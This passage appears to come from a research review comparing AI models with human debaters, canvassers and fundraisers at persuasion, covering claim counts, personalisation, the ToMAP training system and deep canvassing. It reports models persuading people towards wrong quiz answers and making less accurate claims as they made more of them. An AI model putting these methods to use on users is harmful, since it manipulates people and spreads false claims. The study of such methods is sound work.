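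The result depended on the model. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, although it was still better at persuading quiz-takers to choose wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first study and quiz-takers were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

Claude's lead also shrank as people spent longer dealing with it, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about a point with each one after that. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz-takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Quiz-takers followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

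Liu and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the chat logs. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and this statistically accounted for part of its lead. Emotional tone did not, because Claude's messages were about as positive as people's. But this analysis only counted certain kinds of words. A reply can respond precisely to someone's worries without using any positive or emotional words, so the result is weak evidence about empathy.

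### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The human persuaders in the quiz had a reason to try, but they weren't selected for skill. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who were, in four experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. They used six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the experiments on political opinions, they told every model to persuade mainly by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study of 76,977 people.

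They also tried hard to motivate the human persuaders. The four best in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also received a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as effective as the AI would have earned £7.50.

| Human persuaders | Conversations | Hourly pay | Bonuses | AI's lead, in points |
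|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 1,108 | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 993 | £24 | Prizes, and about £8 per conversation | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | £30 | Prizes, and about £8.50 per conversation | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 1,081 | £30 | Prizes, and about £10 per conversation | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | £140 | Prizes | 5.9 |

AI's lead over every group was statistically significant. Its own effect was about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the elite debaters.

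The coached debaters were 43 of the same debaters, who came back for another attempt. They first spent two four-hour sessions with a training tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. They evidently understood what the AI was doing but could not do nearly as much of it.

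Some people might beat the AI even if the average person doesn't, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, with separate estimates for the coached debaters before and after coaching. The highest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. They had adjusted the estimates towards each group's average, because a persuader with only ten or twenty conversations can do very well by luck. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly better than the AI. About 16 would have been significantly better by chance if all of them had been exactly as good as the AI.

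The human persuaders also differed little from others in their own group. Their underlying effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points, which would put nearly everyone within 1.5 points of their group's average. The researchers could not detect any differences among the 56 elite debaters, yet some of them must have been much better than others at reading people. If that skill mattered a lot in these conversations, it should have produced a wider spread. This evidence is indirect, and the spread is hard to estimate from so few conversations per person, but it counts against the idea that empathy was decisive here.

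The tournament winners beat the random laypeople by 2.5 points. They also had more practice and better pay, so the difference may not come entirely from talent.

AI's lead over human experts was larger among listeners who were relatively opposed to the policy at the start (8.7 points) than among those who were relatively favourable (3.7 points), although we might expect human experts to do relatively well with opponents, who seem to need careful handling. The difference is partly because favourable listeners had less room to move, since someone who starts at 85 out of 100 can't rise by more than 15. The lead was also a little larger among listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points), as we would expect if the AI's advantage came mostly from giving people information.

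Some features of the experiments may have held the human persuaders back. The software blocked copying and pasting, to prevent the use of AI-written text, and didn't let people type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send facts much faster. Other possible flaws seem less serious. In the first two experiments, slightly more listeners dropped out when talking with people than with AI, but AI stayed ahead even under pessimistic assumptions about how the missing listeners would have answered. The human persuaders also didn't get worse over successive conversations, so fatigue doesn't explain the gap.

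### Real donations, and opinions months later

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Donating requires listeners to give something up, unlike changing a number on a scale. Professional fundraisers might also be better at asking for money than at arguing about the monarchy or the state pension age. The canvassers knew the cause well, and their company had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

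In the latest version of the paper, people who talked to a canvasser gave away 6.6 percentage points more of their £1 bonus than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave away 21.3 points more. In the first version, these effects were 6.4 and 17.2 points. Claude's effect was roughly three times the canvassers' in both versions.

This time, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on what an individual donation achieves in practice, because earlier research had found that the fact-heavy conversations that change people's opinions are less effective at getting them to act. A fundraiser using this approach would tell the embarrassed man at the door exactly what his £3 would pay for, whether or not she had noticed his embarrassment.

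The stakes were low, since most people can give up £1 without thinking much about it. Persuading someone to set up a monthly payment may require trust that a ten-minute chat can't build.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers also gave the listeners from the donation experiment another £1, and could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation on how much the listeners donated.

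The human persuaders' effects also shrank substantially by the follow-up, so these experiments don't support the idea that a persuader who understands someone changes their mind for longer than information does. The follow-up wasn't in the plan the researchers registered in advance, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than the main results.

All the listeners were paid to take part, whereas most people who don't want to hear a political argument can close the window. Simon thinks the hard part of persuasion is getting someone's attention, and that arguing well once you have it is relatively easy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the models' success in experiments has not carried over to the real world, and sums up the problem as "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

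Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees about the gap and defines persuasion to include much more than conversation, such as building relationships and capturing attention. Linch also places the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person, well above the typical professional. No experiment has compared an AI with anyone like that in the setting where they are at their best. Hackenburg and colleagues have therefore established that AI can reach and exceed expert level in typed conversations between strangers who have agreed to talk. This is a narrower result than "AI is more persuasive than experts", but the advantage still needs explaining.

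### Slowing the AI down

The most obvious difference between the AI and the human experts was how much they wrote. The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI won because its speed let it fit more fact-checkable claims into a conversation.

To test this, they made a slowed version of the AI that wrote about as much as the debaters did and took about as long to reply. Models tend to ignore exact word limits, so each day the researchers adjusted the length they asked for, until the average over the whole experiment matched the debaters'. They then randomly assigned listeners to the slowed AI, the full-speed AI, a coached debater or the neutral control chat. Slowing the AI down had these effects:

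| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words per message | From 294 to about 51 |
| Delay before each reply | From under a second to about 92 seconds |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | From about 37 to about 12 |
| Persuasive effect | Down 4.2 points |
| Listeners' rating of how strong the arguments were | Down 11.8 points |
| Listeners' rating of how much they had learned | Down 11.8 points |
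| How understood listeners felt | Down 6.8 points |
| How much they enjoyed the conversation | Down 6.4 points |
| How human their partner seemed | Up 7.5 points |

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. Since the model and strategy were the same as before, this is strong evidence that the AI's lead over the experts depended on writing more, writing faster, or both. It also suggests that seeming human didn't help much, because the full-speed AI seemed less human and persuaded people more.

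Hackenburg and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that the slowed AI was less persuasive because it gave less information. Listeners' opinion of the arguments fell further than their sense of being understood, as we would expect if the slowed AI had mainly become less informative and, to a lesser extent, less warm.

They also compared 13 conditions, made up of various human groups and AI models, on the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation and the average effect on opinion. The conditions with more claims had larger effects, and the number of claims could account for 89% of the variation between the conditions' average effects ($R^2 = 0.89$). The relationship was about as strong among only the human groups or only the AI models.

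The number of claims matters here, whether they are true or false. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A listener who can't check a claim during the conversation may find a false one as convincing as a true one.

### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

A very high $R^2$ between 13 averages is less conclusive than it looks, because the conditions with many claims also had longer messages, faster replies and, mostly, an AI doing the writing. Anything that rose with the number of claims would show a similar relationship with persuasion, including how detailed a reply was, how confident it sounded or how fully it dealt with what the listener had just said.

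Cause and effect may also run partly the other way. Listeners could end a conversation after the second exchange, so those who found the discussion worthwhile probably stayed longer and heard more claims. They might also have been easier to persuade to begin with.

The researchers' own figures allow a rough check. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims should add the same number of points, $b$, to the effect:

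$$\text{effect} \approx a + b \log_2(\text{claims})$$

The full-speed AI made 37 claims and the slowed AI made 12, a difference of about 1.6 doublings. The full-speed AI's effect was 4.2 points larger, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling of the number of claims.

After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to just under 5. The slowed AI made 12 claims, about 1.4 doublings more than the coached debaters. At 2.6 points per doubling, it should have beaten them by about 3.6 points, but it tied with them.

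So the debaters were more persuasive per claim than the slowed AI. A statistical model that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to the individual conversations weakly supports this. When they left out the slowed AI, people and AI were about equally persuasive for a given number of claims. When they included it, people were 1.4 points ahead, which just misses the usual threshold for significance.

There are several possible reasons for this:

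- The debaters may have chosen better claims. They knew the topics well, and one fact that answers a listener's actual worry could easily be worth three that don't.
- Slowing the AI may have harmed it in other ways. Waiting a minute and a half for a 50-word message that reads like a compressed leaflet is probably quite annoying.
- The software that counted the claims may find more of them in an AI's tidy prose than in a debater's quick replies, even when both contain the same information.
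- The debaters may have had some other advantage, such as a better sense of when to press a point and when to concede one.

The first and last of these would involve cognitive empathy, at least in part, but the experiment doesn't separate them from the other two. The quantity of information probably still explains much of the AI's lead, because the lead disappeared when the quantity fell. But the number of claims alone doesn't fully explain why some persuaders do better than others.

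### Was empathy unnecessary?

If information was the source of the AI's advantage, empathy may not have been, and several results point that way.

The human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening, rather than facts, in 71% of conversations. These conversations changed opinions no more than the fact-led ones did. If listening and values were the key to persuading strangers, we would expect them to have changed opinions more. However, the approaches were not assigned at random. A debater may have started telling stories because the listener had already dismissed the facts, and such a listener would be harder to persuade. The persuaders' descriptions of their own conversations also may not be very accurate.

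*Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (University of British Columbia, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment with a similar result. Thirty-three people pretended to be deciding whether to go vegan, buy an electric car or go to graduate school, then chatted with either a human persuader or GPT-4. The human persuaders were better at asking questions about the other person, but GPT-4 made more arguments, wrote more and was more persuasive on all three topics. This would be weak evidence by itself, because there were few participants and they were only playing a part. But it fits the pattern in MindGames, where o3 asked human listeners hardly any questions and still did at least as well as the human persuaders.

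The other results are less clear evidence against empathy. Slowing the AI down is the best test of causes in these experiments, but besides changing the amount of information, it also made listeners feel less understood. That drop was more than half as large as the drop in their rating of the arguments.

This was probably unavoidable. One of the policies was that the UK should raise the state pension age. Suppose a listener objects that her father was a roofer and could barely climb a ladder at 60. In 300 words, a persuader can acknowledge what the work did to him, explain how a higher pension age could come with earlier retirement for people in heavy jobs, and add five or six facts about the cost of pensions. A 50-word reply can perhaps do two of those three things. If it is less persuasive, that could be because it lacks the facts, no longer addresses her father's situation, or no longer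 connects the two.

This also makes information harder to separate from tailoring. The sentence about early retirement for people in heavy jobs would count as information, and the software might well record it as a claim. But a persuader would choose it only after working out what was bothering her.

Another difficulty is that Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade by supplying information, and never tested a model told to listen, ask questions or show that it understood. We can't tell from their experiments whether an AI guided by empathy would have done worse, equally well or better. The models could also still use whatever understanding they had while following these instructions, since informing people still requires reading what they write and deciding which facts to mention.

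In the donation experiment, Claude was told to explain what a donation achieves, and its instructions didn't mention empathy. Listeners still rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. They also rated it higher on stirring their emotions, helping them plan their donation, and several other techniques it hadn't been told to use.

Taken literally, these ratings mean that Claude expressed more empathy than people who ask strangers for money every day, and this may have contributed to its success. But Claude beat the canvassers on every persuasive technique listed, so listeners who were impressed by it may have rated it higher on everything. In that case the ratings, including those of the slowed AI, would be weak evidence about empathy in particular. Under either interpretation, the ratings don't show that the AI won without empathy, but they make it hard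 to argue that the canvassers lost because of a warmth that the AI lacked, at least in text, where a canvasser can't use her voice or face.

Even when slowed down and limited to 50 words a message, the AI was about as persuasive as elite debaters who had been coached in its methods. Writing more and faster explains how the AI got ahead of the experts, but not how it matched them here. It may have done so by knowing more facts, since it still made over twice as many claims. It may also have been good at picking facts that suited its listener, which takes cognitive empathy. To find out which, researchers would have to hold the length, speed and number of claims constant, and vary only how much the AI knows about its listener or how much it uses what the listener says.

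## Does knowing about the listener make a model more persuasive?

Several experiments come close to that test by giving some persuaders information about their listeners and withholding it from others. Researchers call this personalisation or microtargeting, terms that cover several different steps.

Having facts about a listener, working out the listener's state during the conversation and choosing words to fit are separate steps, and a persuader can manage one without the others. Suppose that before a fundraiser knocks on a door, her charity tells her that the man who lives there is 52 and stopped donating last year. When he says that it isn't a good month, she infers that he is short of money and decides to mention a single gift of £3, but she could have known all about him and still read out her usual script.

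Most of the experiments vary only the facts a persuader has about the listener in advance, then measure opinions or donations at the end. If the facts make no difference, they may have been irrelevant, the persuader may have used them badly, or it may have learned the same facts from the conversation.

### The largest test

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments of this kind in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. These experiments are why the later tests against debaters relied on information. The study included 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, they talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The researchers measured opinions the same way as in the later tests.

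The researchers used personal information in three ways:

- They added the participant's opening rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the explanation and nine other details, such as age, party and education.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. With the same details to hand, it picked the most promising of 12 or more draft replies at each turn.

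Across all the methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a twentieth of the whole effect. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

More elaborate methods did not clearly do better. In the second experiment, personal information added about 0.9 points when a reward model chose the open models' replies, and 0.25 points when those models had no persuasion training. In the third, which used only commercial models, it added 0.35 points with a reward model and 0.77 without one. All of these differences are small enough to be noise.

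### Eight ways to argue

Instructions about how to argue made a bigger difference. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts:

| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Difference from the basic prompt, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Mega | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in Parliament | +1.26 |
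| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar people | +0.04 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a story | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views first, then argue | −1.53 |

The information prompt had an effect of 10.60 points and the basic prompt 8.34. The two worst prompts depended most on the listener, since a model can't appeal to someone's values or respond to their views without first finding out what they are. The mega prompt let the model pick whichever strategy suited the listener, but it did worse than the information prompt, which had the model give everyone facts.

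This result is evidence against the instructions, and only indirectly against understanding. A model that follows a deep canvassing prompt may ask its questions mechanically. It also spends several of its ten turns on them, whereas the human version was designed for longer conversations at the door. The penalty for deep canvassing varied from 0.7 to 3.5 points between experiments, so its size depends a lot on the models or the circumstances. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues limit their conclusion to these strategies as the models carried them out, and suggest that people may find an AI less empathic when it listens or tells stories.

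The information prompt was also not always the most persuasive. In the first conversations of the first experiment, the debate prompt beat the basic one by 2.0 points and the information prompt beat it by 1.4, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. The debate prompt produced fewer fact-checkable claims per conversation than the information prompt (5.7 compared with 8.9). Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

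The models were less accurate when they made more claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. With the same information prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Another model checked the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

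False claims were probably a by-product of this strategy, not the reason it worked. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make facts up, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. They estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training would raise the effect to 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### GPT-4 in a timed debate

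A smaller experiment appeared to show that personal information matters a great deal. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans for 600 debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Both sides had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

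Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after. The results are changes in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent, compared with debates against a person who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Had personal data? | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
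| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

An 81.2% increase turns even odds into odds of 1.812 to 1. If we compare one debate against GPT-4 with data and one against a person without it, and leave out ties, GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

This shows that GPT-4 with data beat ordinary people without it. To find out whether the data helped, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have done nothing for GPT-4 or may have more than doubled its odds. It is also uncertain whether people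 gained nothing from the data, which they had only a few minutes to read and use.

If data about its opponent did help GPT-4, the format may explain why it helped more than in the British experiments. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. They found no difference in its writing style with and without the data, and suspect that it raised different issues when it had the data. The debates were also an odd setting for persuasion. In every condition except GPT-4 with data, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to defend, perhaps because arguing for a position makes people more inclined to believe it.

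### Messages matched to personality or party

Other researchers test single messages rather than conversations. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality, politics, moral values or regulatory focus (roughly, whether they care more about making gains or avoiding losses). In seven sub-studies on consumer products, political appeals and health, they found that matched messages could influence people's attitudes and stated intentions.

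Results for political messages have been weaker. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024, *Reply to Teeny and Matz*) report that tailoring political messages to readers' demographics did not make the messages more persuasive. They tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they regard their result as a lower bound on what targeting by language models could achieve.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write messages using the language and beliefs of Democrats or Republicans, without naming the party, and showed them to 4,955 Americans. Messages in the style of the reader's own party did 1.2 points better than plain messages when they argued for a position and 1.3 points worse when they argued against one, but neither difference was significant. Matching the reader's party did seem to matter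 for messages claiming that American elections are rigged, where own-party messages beat other-party messages by 4.3 points, and for messages opposing vaccine mandates, where the gap was 3.7 points.

Readers recognised which party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so the experiment may have tested the effect of a poor imitation more than that of a good one. The experiment also compared GPT-4 with professional political consultants, and GPT-4's plain messages were 2 to 3 points more persuasive than theirs. GPT-4 had therefore reached expert level, at least for single written messages, without knowing anything about the individual reader.

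### Why do the results differ?

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. People may rate a tailored message as more persuasive without changing their minds any further, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats ratings and changes of mind as separate outcomes.

Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation comes from studies that lacked a comparison group. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three experiments in which every participant received chatbot answers tailored to their political preferences. A later analysis of the conversations ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy, but the advantage disappeared in a fourth experiment that included people who received untailored answers. Tailoring had probably been common in conversations that would have been persuasive anyway.

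"Personalisation" can also mean different things. *Personalized to Persuade* distinguishes signals that a message is meant for you from content matching, which changes the argument to fit whatever is driving your behaviour. A fundraiser who says "As a fellow parent" is using a signal. If she realises that a potential donor thinks the charity doesn't accept single gifts, and so tells him that it does, she is matching content, which takes far more insight. Age and political party are weak guides to that kind of belief.

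Even perfect knowledge of the listener helps only if different people need different arguments. Let $e_a(x)$ be the effect of argument $a$ on listener $x$. The most that a persuader limited to one argument can gain from tailoring is:

$$\text{gain} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \max_a e_a(x) \; - \; \max_a \left[\text{average over } x \text{ of } e_a(x)\right]$$

Suppose half of a town's residents rent their homes and half own them, and a persuader wants their support for building flats on an old car park. An argument about lower rents moves renters by 12 points and owners by 6, an average of 9. An argument about more customers for local shops moves both groups by 8. A persuader who can't tell renters from owners should use the rent argument on everyone. One who can tell them apart can use the rent argument on renters and the shops argument on owners, for an average of 10, so tailoring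 adds 1 point. If the rent argument moved owners by 9 points instead of 6, it would be the best choice for both groups, and tailoring would add nothing.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think the small gain they found supports theories that people respond to political arguments in much the same way. Another possible explanation is that a model can make more than one argument in a nine-minute conversation, so knowing which one will work matters less. That would fit with a larger benefit in debates where GPT-4 was limited to two sentences at a time, if that larger benefit is real.

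There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalisation. Most of the others measured whether people changed their minds but not the psychological process behind the change.

### Persuaders with a built-in model of the listener

Knowing someone's age is a long way from knowing which objections they still hold. Two systems try to track such things during the conversation.

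ToMAP, the system by Han and colleagues that anticipates objections, works in four steps:

1. The persuader lists three claims that someone might make against its position.
2. A small separate program reads the conversation so far and estimates, on a five-point scale, how far the listener agrees with each of them.
3. The persuader receives these estimates, thinks, and writes its next message.
4. During training, it earns a reward that depends on how far the message changed the listener's agreement.

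If the listener's agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from $S_0$ to $S_1$, the reward is:

$$r = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{1 - S_0}$$

Raising a listener's agreement from 0.2 to 0.4 earns a reward of 0.25, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 earns 0.5 because agreement had less room to rise. If agreement falls, the formula divides the change by $S_0$ instead, and the reward is negative.

Han and colleagues also trained versions with some of the pieces missing. These are the average shifts in agreement, in points out of 100, when a small model called Qwen2.5-3B tried to persuade the model it had trained against:

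| Version of the persuader | Shift |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.4 |
| Training, no information about the listener | 14.7 |
| Training, with the list of objections only | 11.9 |
| Training, with objections and estimated agreement (ToMAP) | 19.2 |
| Training, with objections and the listener's true agreement | 19.4 |

Practice alone produced more than half of the improvement, but knowing which objections the listener held clearly helped further. Giving the model a list of possible objections without indicating which ones the listener held was worse than giving it no list. The estimates of the listener's objections were good enough that replacing them with the true ones barely helped. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also made small models much more persuasive by training them against other models, without adding anything to track the listener.

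Models without this training hardly benefited from the same information. GPT-4o improved from 10.2 to 11.7 points, less than the 12.1 it reached when simply prompted to think for longer, and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve at all. This suggests that a model may have information about what the listener thinks and fail to use it, which could be one reason personalisation often disappoints. It can't be the only reason, because the British experiments also trained models on personal information and still gained less than a point. Models also don't fail this way on every task, since o3 used such information well in MindGames.

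ToMAP's gains depended on the listener. When the listener was a Llama model that ToMAP had not trained with, the Qwen version of ToMAP did slightly worse than the version trained without listener information. The listeners were all models. Human experts read 100 of the transcripts and judged the listener's final opinion, and their judgments matched the listener's own rating in 78% of cases. This shows that the models' stated opinions usually fit what they had said, but it doesn't test whether the same arguments would persuade a person.

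The system by Ma and colleagues looks for precedents. It summarises the conversation, finds the five most similar moments in a library of 404 labelled dialogues, and counts how many of those listeners were unwilling, hesitant or willing. It then combines these proportions with the language model's own estimate and picks the likeliest desire $d$:

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \left[\alpha P_{\text{model}}(d) + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{library}}(d)\right]$$

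With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the model's estimate and the precedents count equally. Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance that a listener is hesitant and a 30% chance that he is unwilling, but four of the five precedents were unwilling and one was hesitant. Unwilling then scores 55% and hesitant 40%, so the system classes him as unwilling despite the model's estimate. It then infers his beliefs, using similar examples as a guide, and chooses one of nine persuasive techniques, such as reflecting feelings or supplying information. The library counts for 70% in that last choice.

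The system scored 54.6% on beliefs and GPT-5 scored 21.8%, a lead of nearly 33 points rather than the 22.8 given in the paper's abstract. But even this system correctly predicted the persuader's next technique only 39.8% of the time.

Ma and colleagues did let people talk to their system, but only six of them. Five linguistics graduate students then compared its messages with GPT-5's. They preferred the system's persuasion in 42.8% of cases and GPT-5's in 26.3%, and judged the rest as ties. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step, the gap narrowed to 42.5% versus 36.3%. Nobody measured whether the six volunteers changed their minds. The library also supplies examples of which technique to use, so the students may have been responding to better technique rather than better understanding.

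### What a model learns without being told

In the British experiments, the model without personal information lacked the participant's opening rating and explanation, but it could read every reply. A participant discussing the pension age, for example, would reveal more about her view in a single message than her age, education and party could. Personalisation gave the other model a head start of perhaps one or two messages. The gain of 0.43 points measures the value of that head start, but it is weak evidence of how much a model gains from understanding what participants say during the conversation.

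To measure how much responding to the listener adds, researchers would need a persuader that cannot respond. The closest equivalent in the British experiments was a fixed 200-word message. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, and conversation added 2.9 more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Some of the extra effect presumably came from answering what people said. But conversations also contain more text and more facts, and they hold people's attention for longer, so the extra effect should not all be credited to understanding.

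A fairer comparison would take two people who start with the same opinion and give them conversations of the same length, but send one of them replies the model had written for somebody else. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) ran a similar test with single donation appeals. Appeals tailored to the reader's demographic group raised more than generic ones in one of its two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong group consistently did worse than both the correctly tailored and the generic ones, probably because readers felt the message wasn't for them. Getting a listener wrong may therefore reduce persuasion more reliably than knowing extra facts about them increases it.

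## Does a persuader have to listen, show empathy or feel it?

Besides personalising its message, a persuader can listen patiently and show sympathy, even if it knows little about the other person. Many campaigners believe that this is what gets people to reconsider. The best tests of that belief involve human canvassers, because researchers have varied how well the canvassers listened independently of what they said.

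### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is persuasion through non-judgemental questions, listening and the exchange of personal stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested it in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and campaigners feared a backlash. An earlier article about canvassing by one of the same campaign groups had been retracted, so the method needed a sound test.

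The 56 canvassers knocked on doors unannounced, asked voters what they thought of the law and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter about a time when people had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how that experience might resemble a transgender person's. The conversations lasted about ten minutes. For comparison, other voters talked about recycling.

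The researchers measured attitudes through a series of online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visits. Among the 501 voters who came to the door, those who had the conversation about transgender people became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a feeling thermometer survey scale. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between voters who had the conversation and those who didn't was still there three months later.

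The conversations also seem to have increased support for the law, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale after six weeks. The first two surveys, which didn't explain the word "transgender", showed no difference. When the researchers showed everyone an advert attacking such laws, support fell in both groups, but the gap remained.

Broockman and Kalla could not tell which part of the conversation was responsible. The canvassers had defined a word, shown a video, asked questions, listened and drawn out a personal memory, and any of these might have helped.

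Kalla and Broockman (2019) tried to narrow this down with three more experiments in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. They thought that people resist persuasion partly because changing their minds means admitting a mistake and makes them feel manipulated. People can also counter an argument. Someone who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they will still compete for jobs. A story is harder to argue with, and voters should find it less embarrassing to concede a point when nobody is judging them.

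The first experiment was about unauthorised immigrants. In the full conversation, canvassers told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion, and didn't criticise what they said. They also corrected common misconceptions and gave arguments for more welcoming policies. A shorter version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the non-judgemental exchange of stories.

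Kalla and Broockman report the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's attitudes normally vary:

$$d = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{canvassed}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

| Conversation | Topic | Average length | Effect ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and arguments, at the door | Unauthorised immigrants | 11 minutes | 0.08 |
| Arguments only, at the door | Unauthorised immigrants | 5 minutes | 0.02 (not significant) |
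| Personal stories, a video story and arguments, at the door | Transgender people | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 |
| A video story and arguments, at the door | Transgender people | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 |
| Personal stories and arguments, by phone | Transgender people | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 |

These effects are small. A $d$ of 0.08 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In the immigration experiment, the share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. But the effect lasted about four and a half months, through an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants. The figures also include people who came to the door but refused to talk. Among those who started the conversation, the effect was about 0.12.

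The full conversation took twice as long as the arguments-only version, so the extra time might have mattered. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the shorter conversation with something else would only have created another difference between the two. In their second experiment, the longer conversation did no better than the shorter one, which gives them some support.

That experiment also suggests that voters don't have to talk about their own lives. In the shorter version, canvassers showed a video in which a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilets. 12% of these voters told their own story, compared with 69% in the longer version. Both versions worked, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference between them. But the canvassers still discussed the video without judging the voter, so none of the three experiments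 tested whether a story works without that kind of listening.

### Taking the listening out

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Listen for a change?*. Professional canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened in a high-quality, non-judgemental way. They measured attitudes straight afterwards and again five weeks later.

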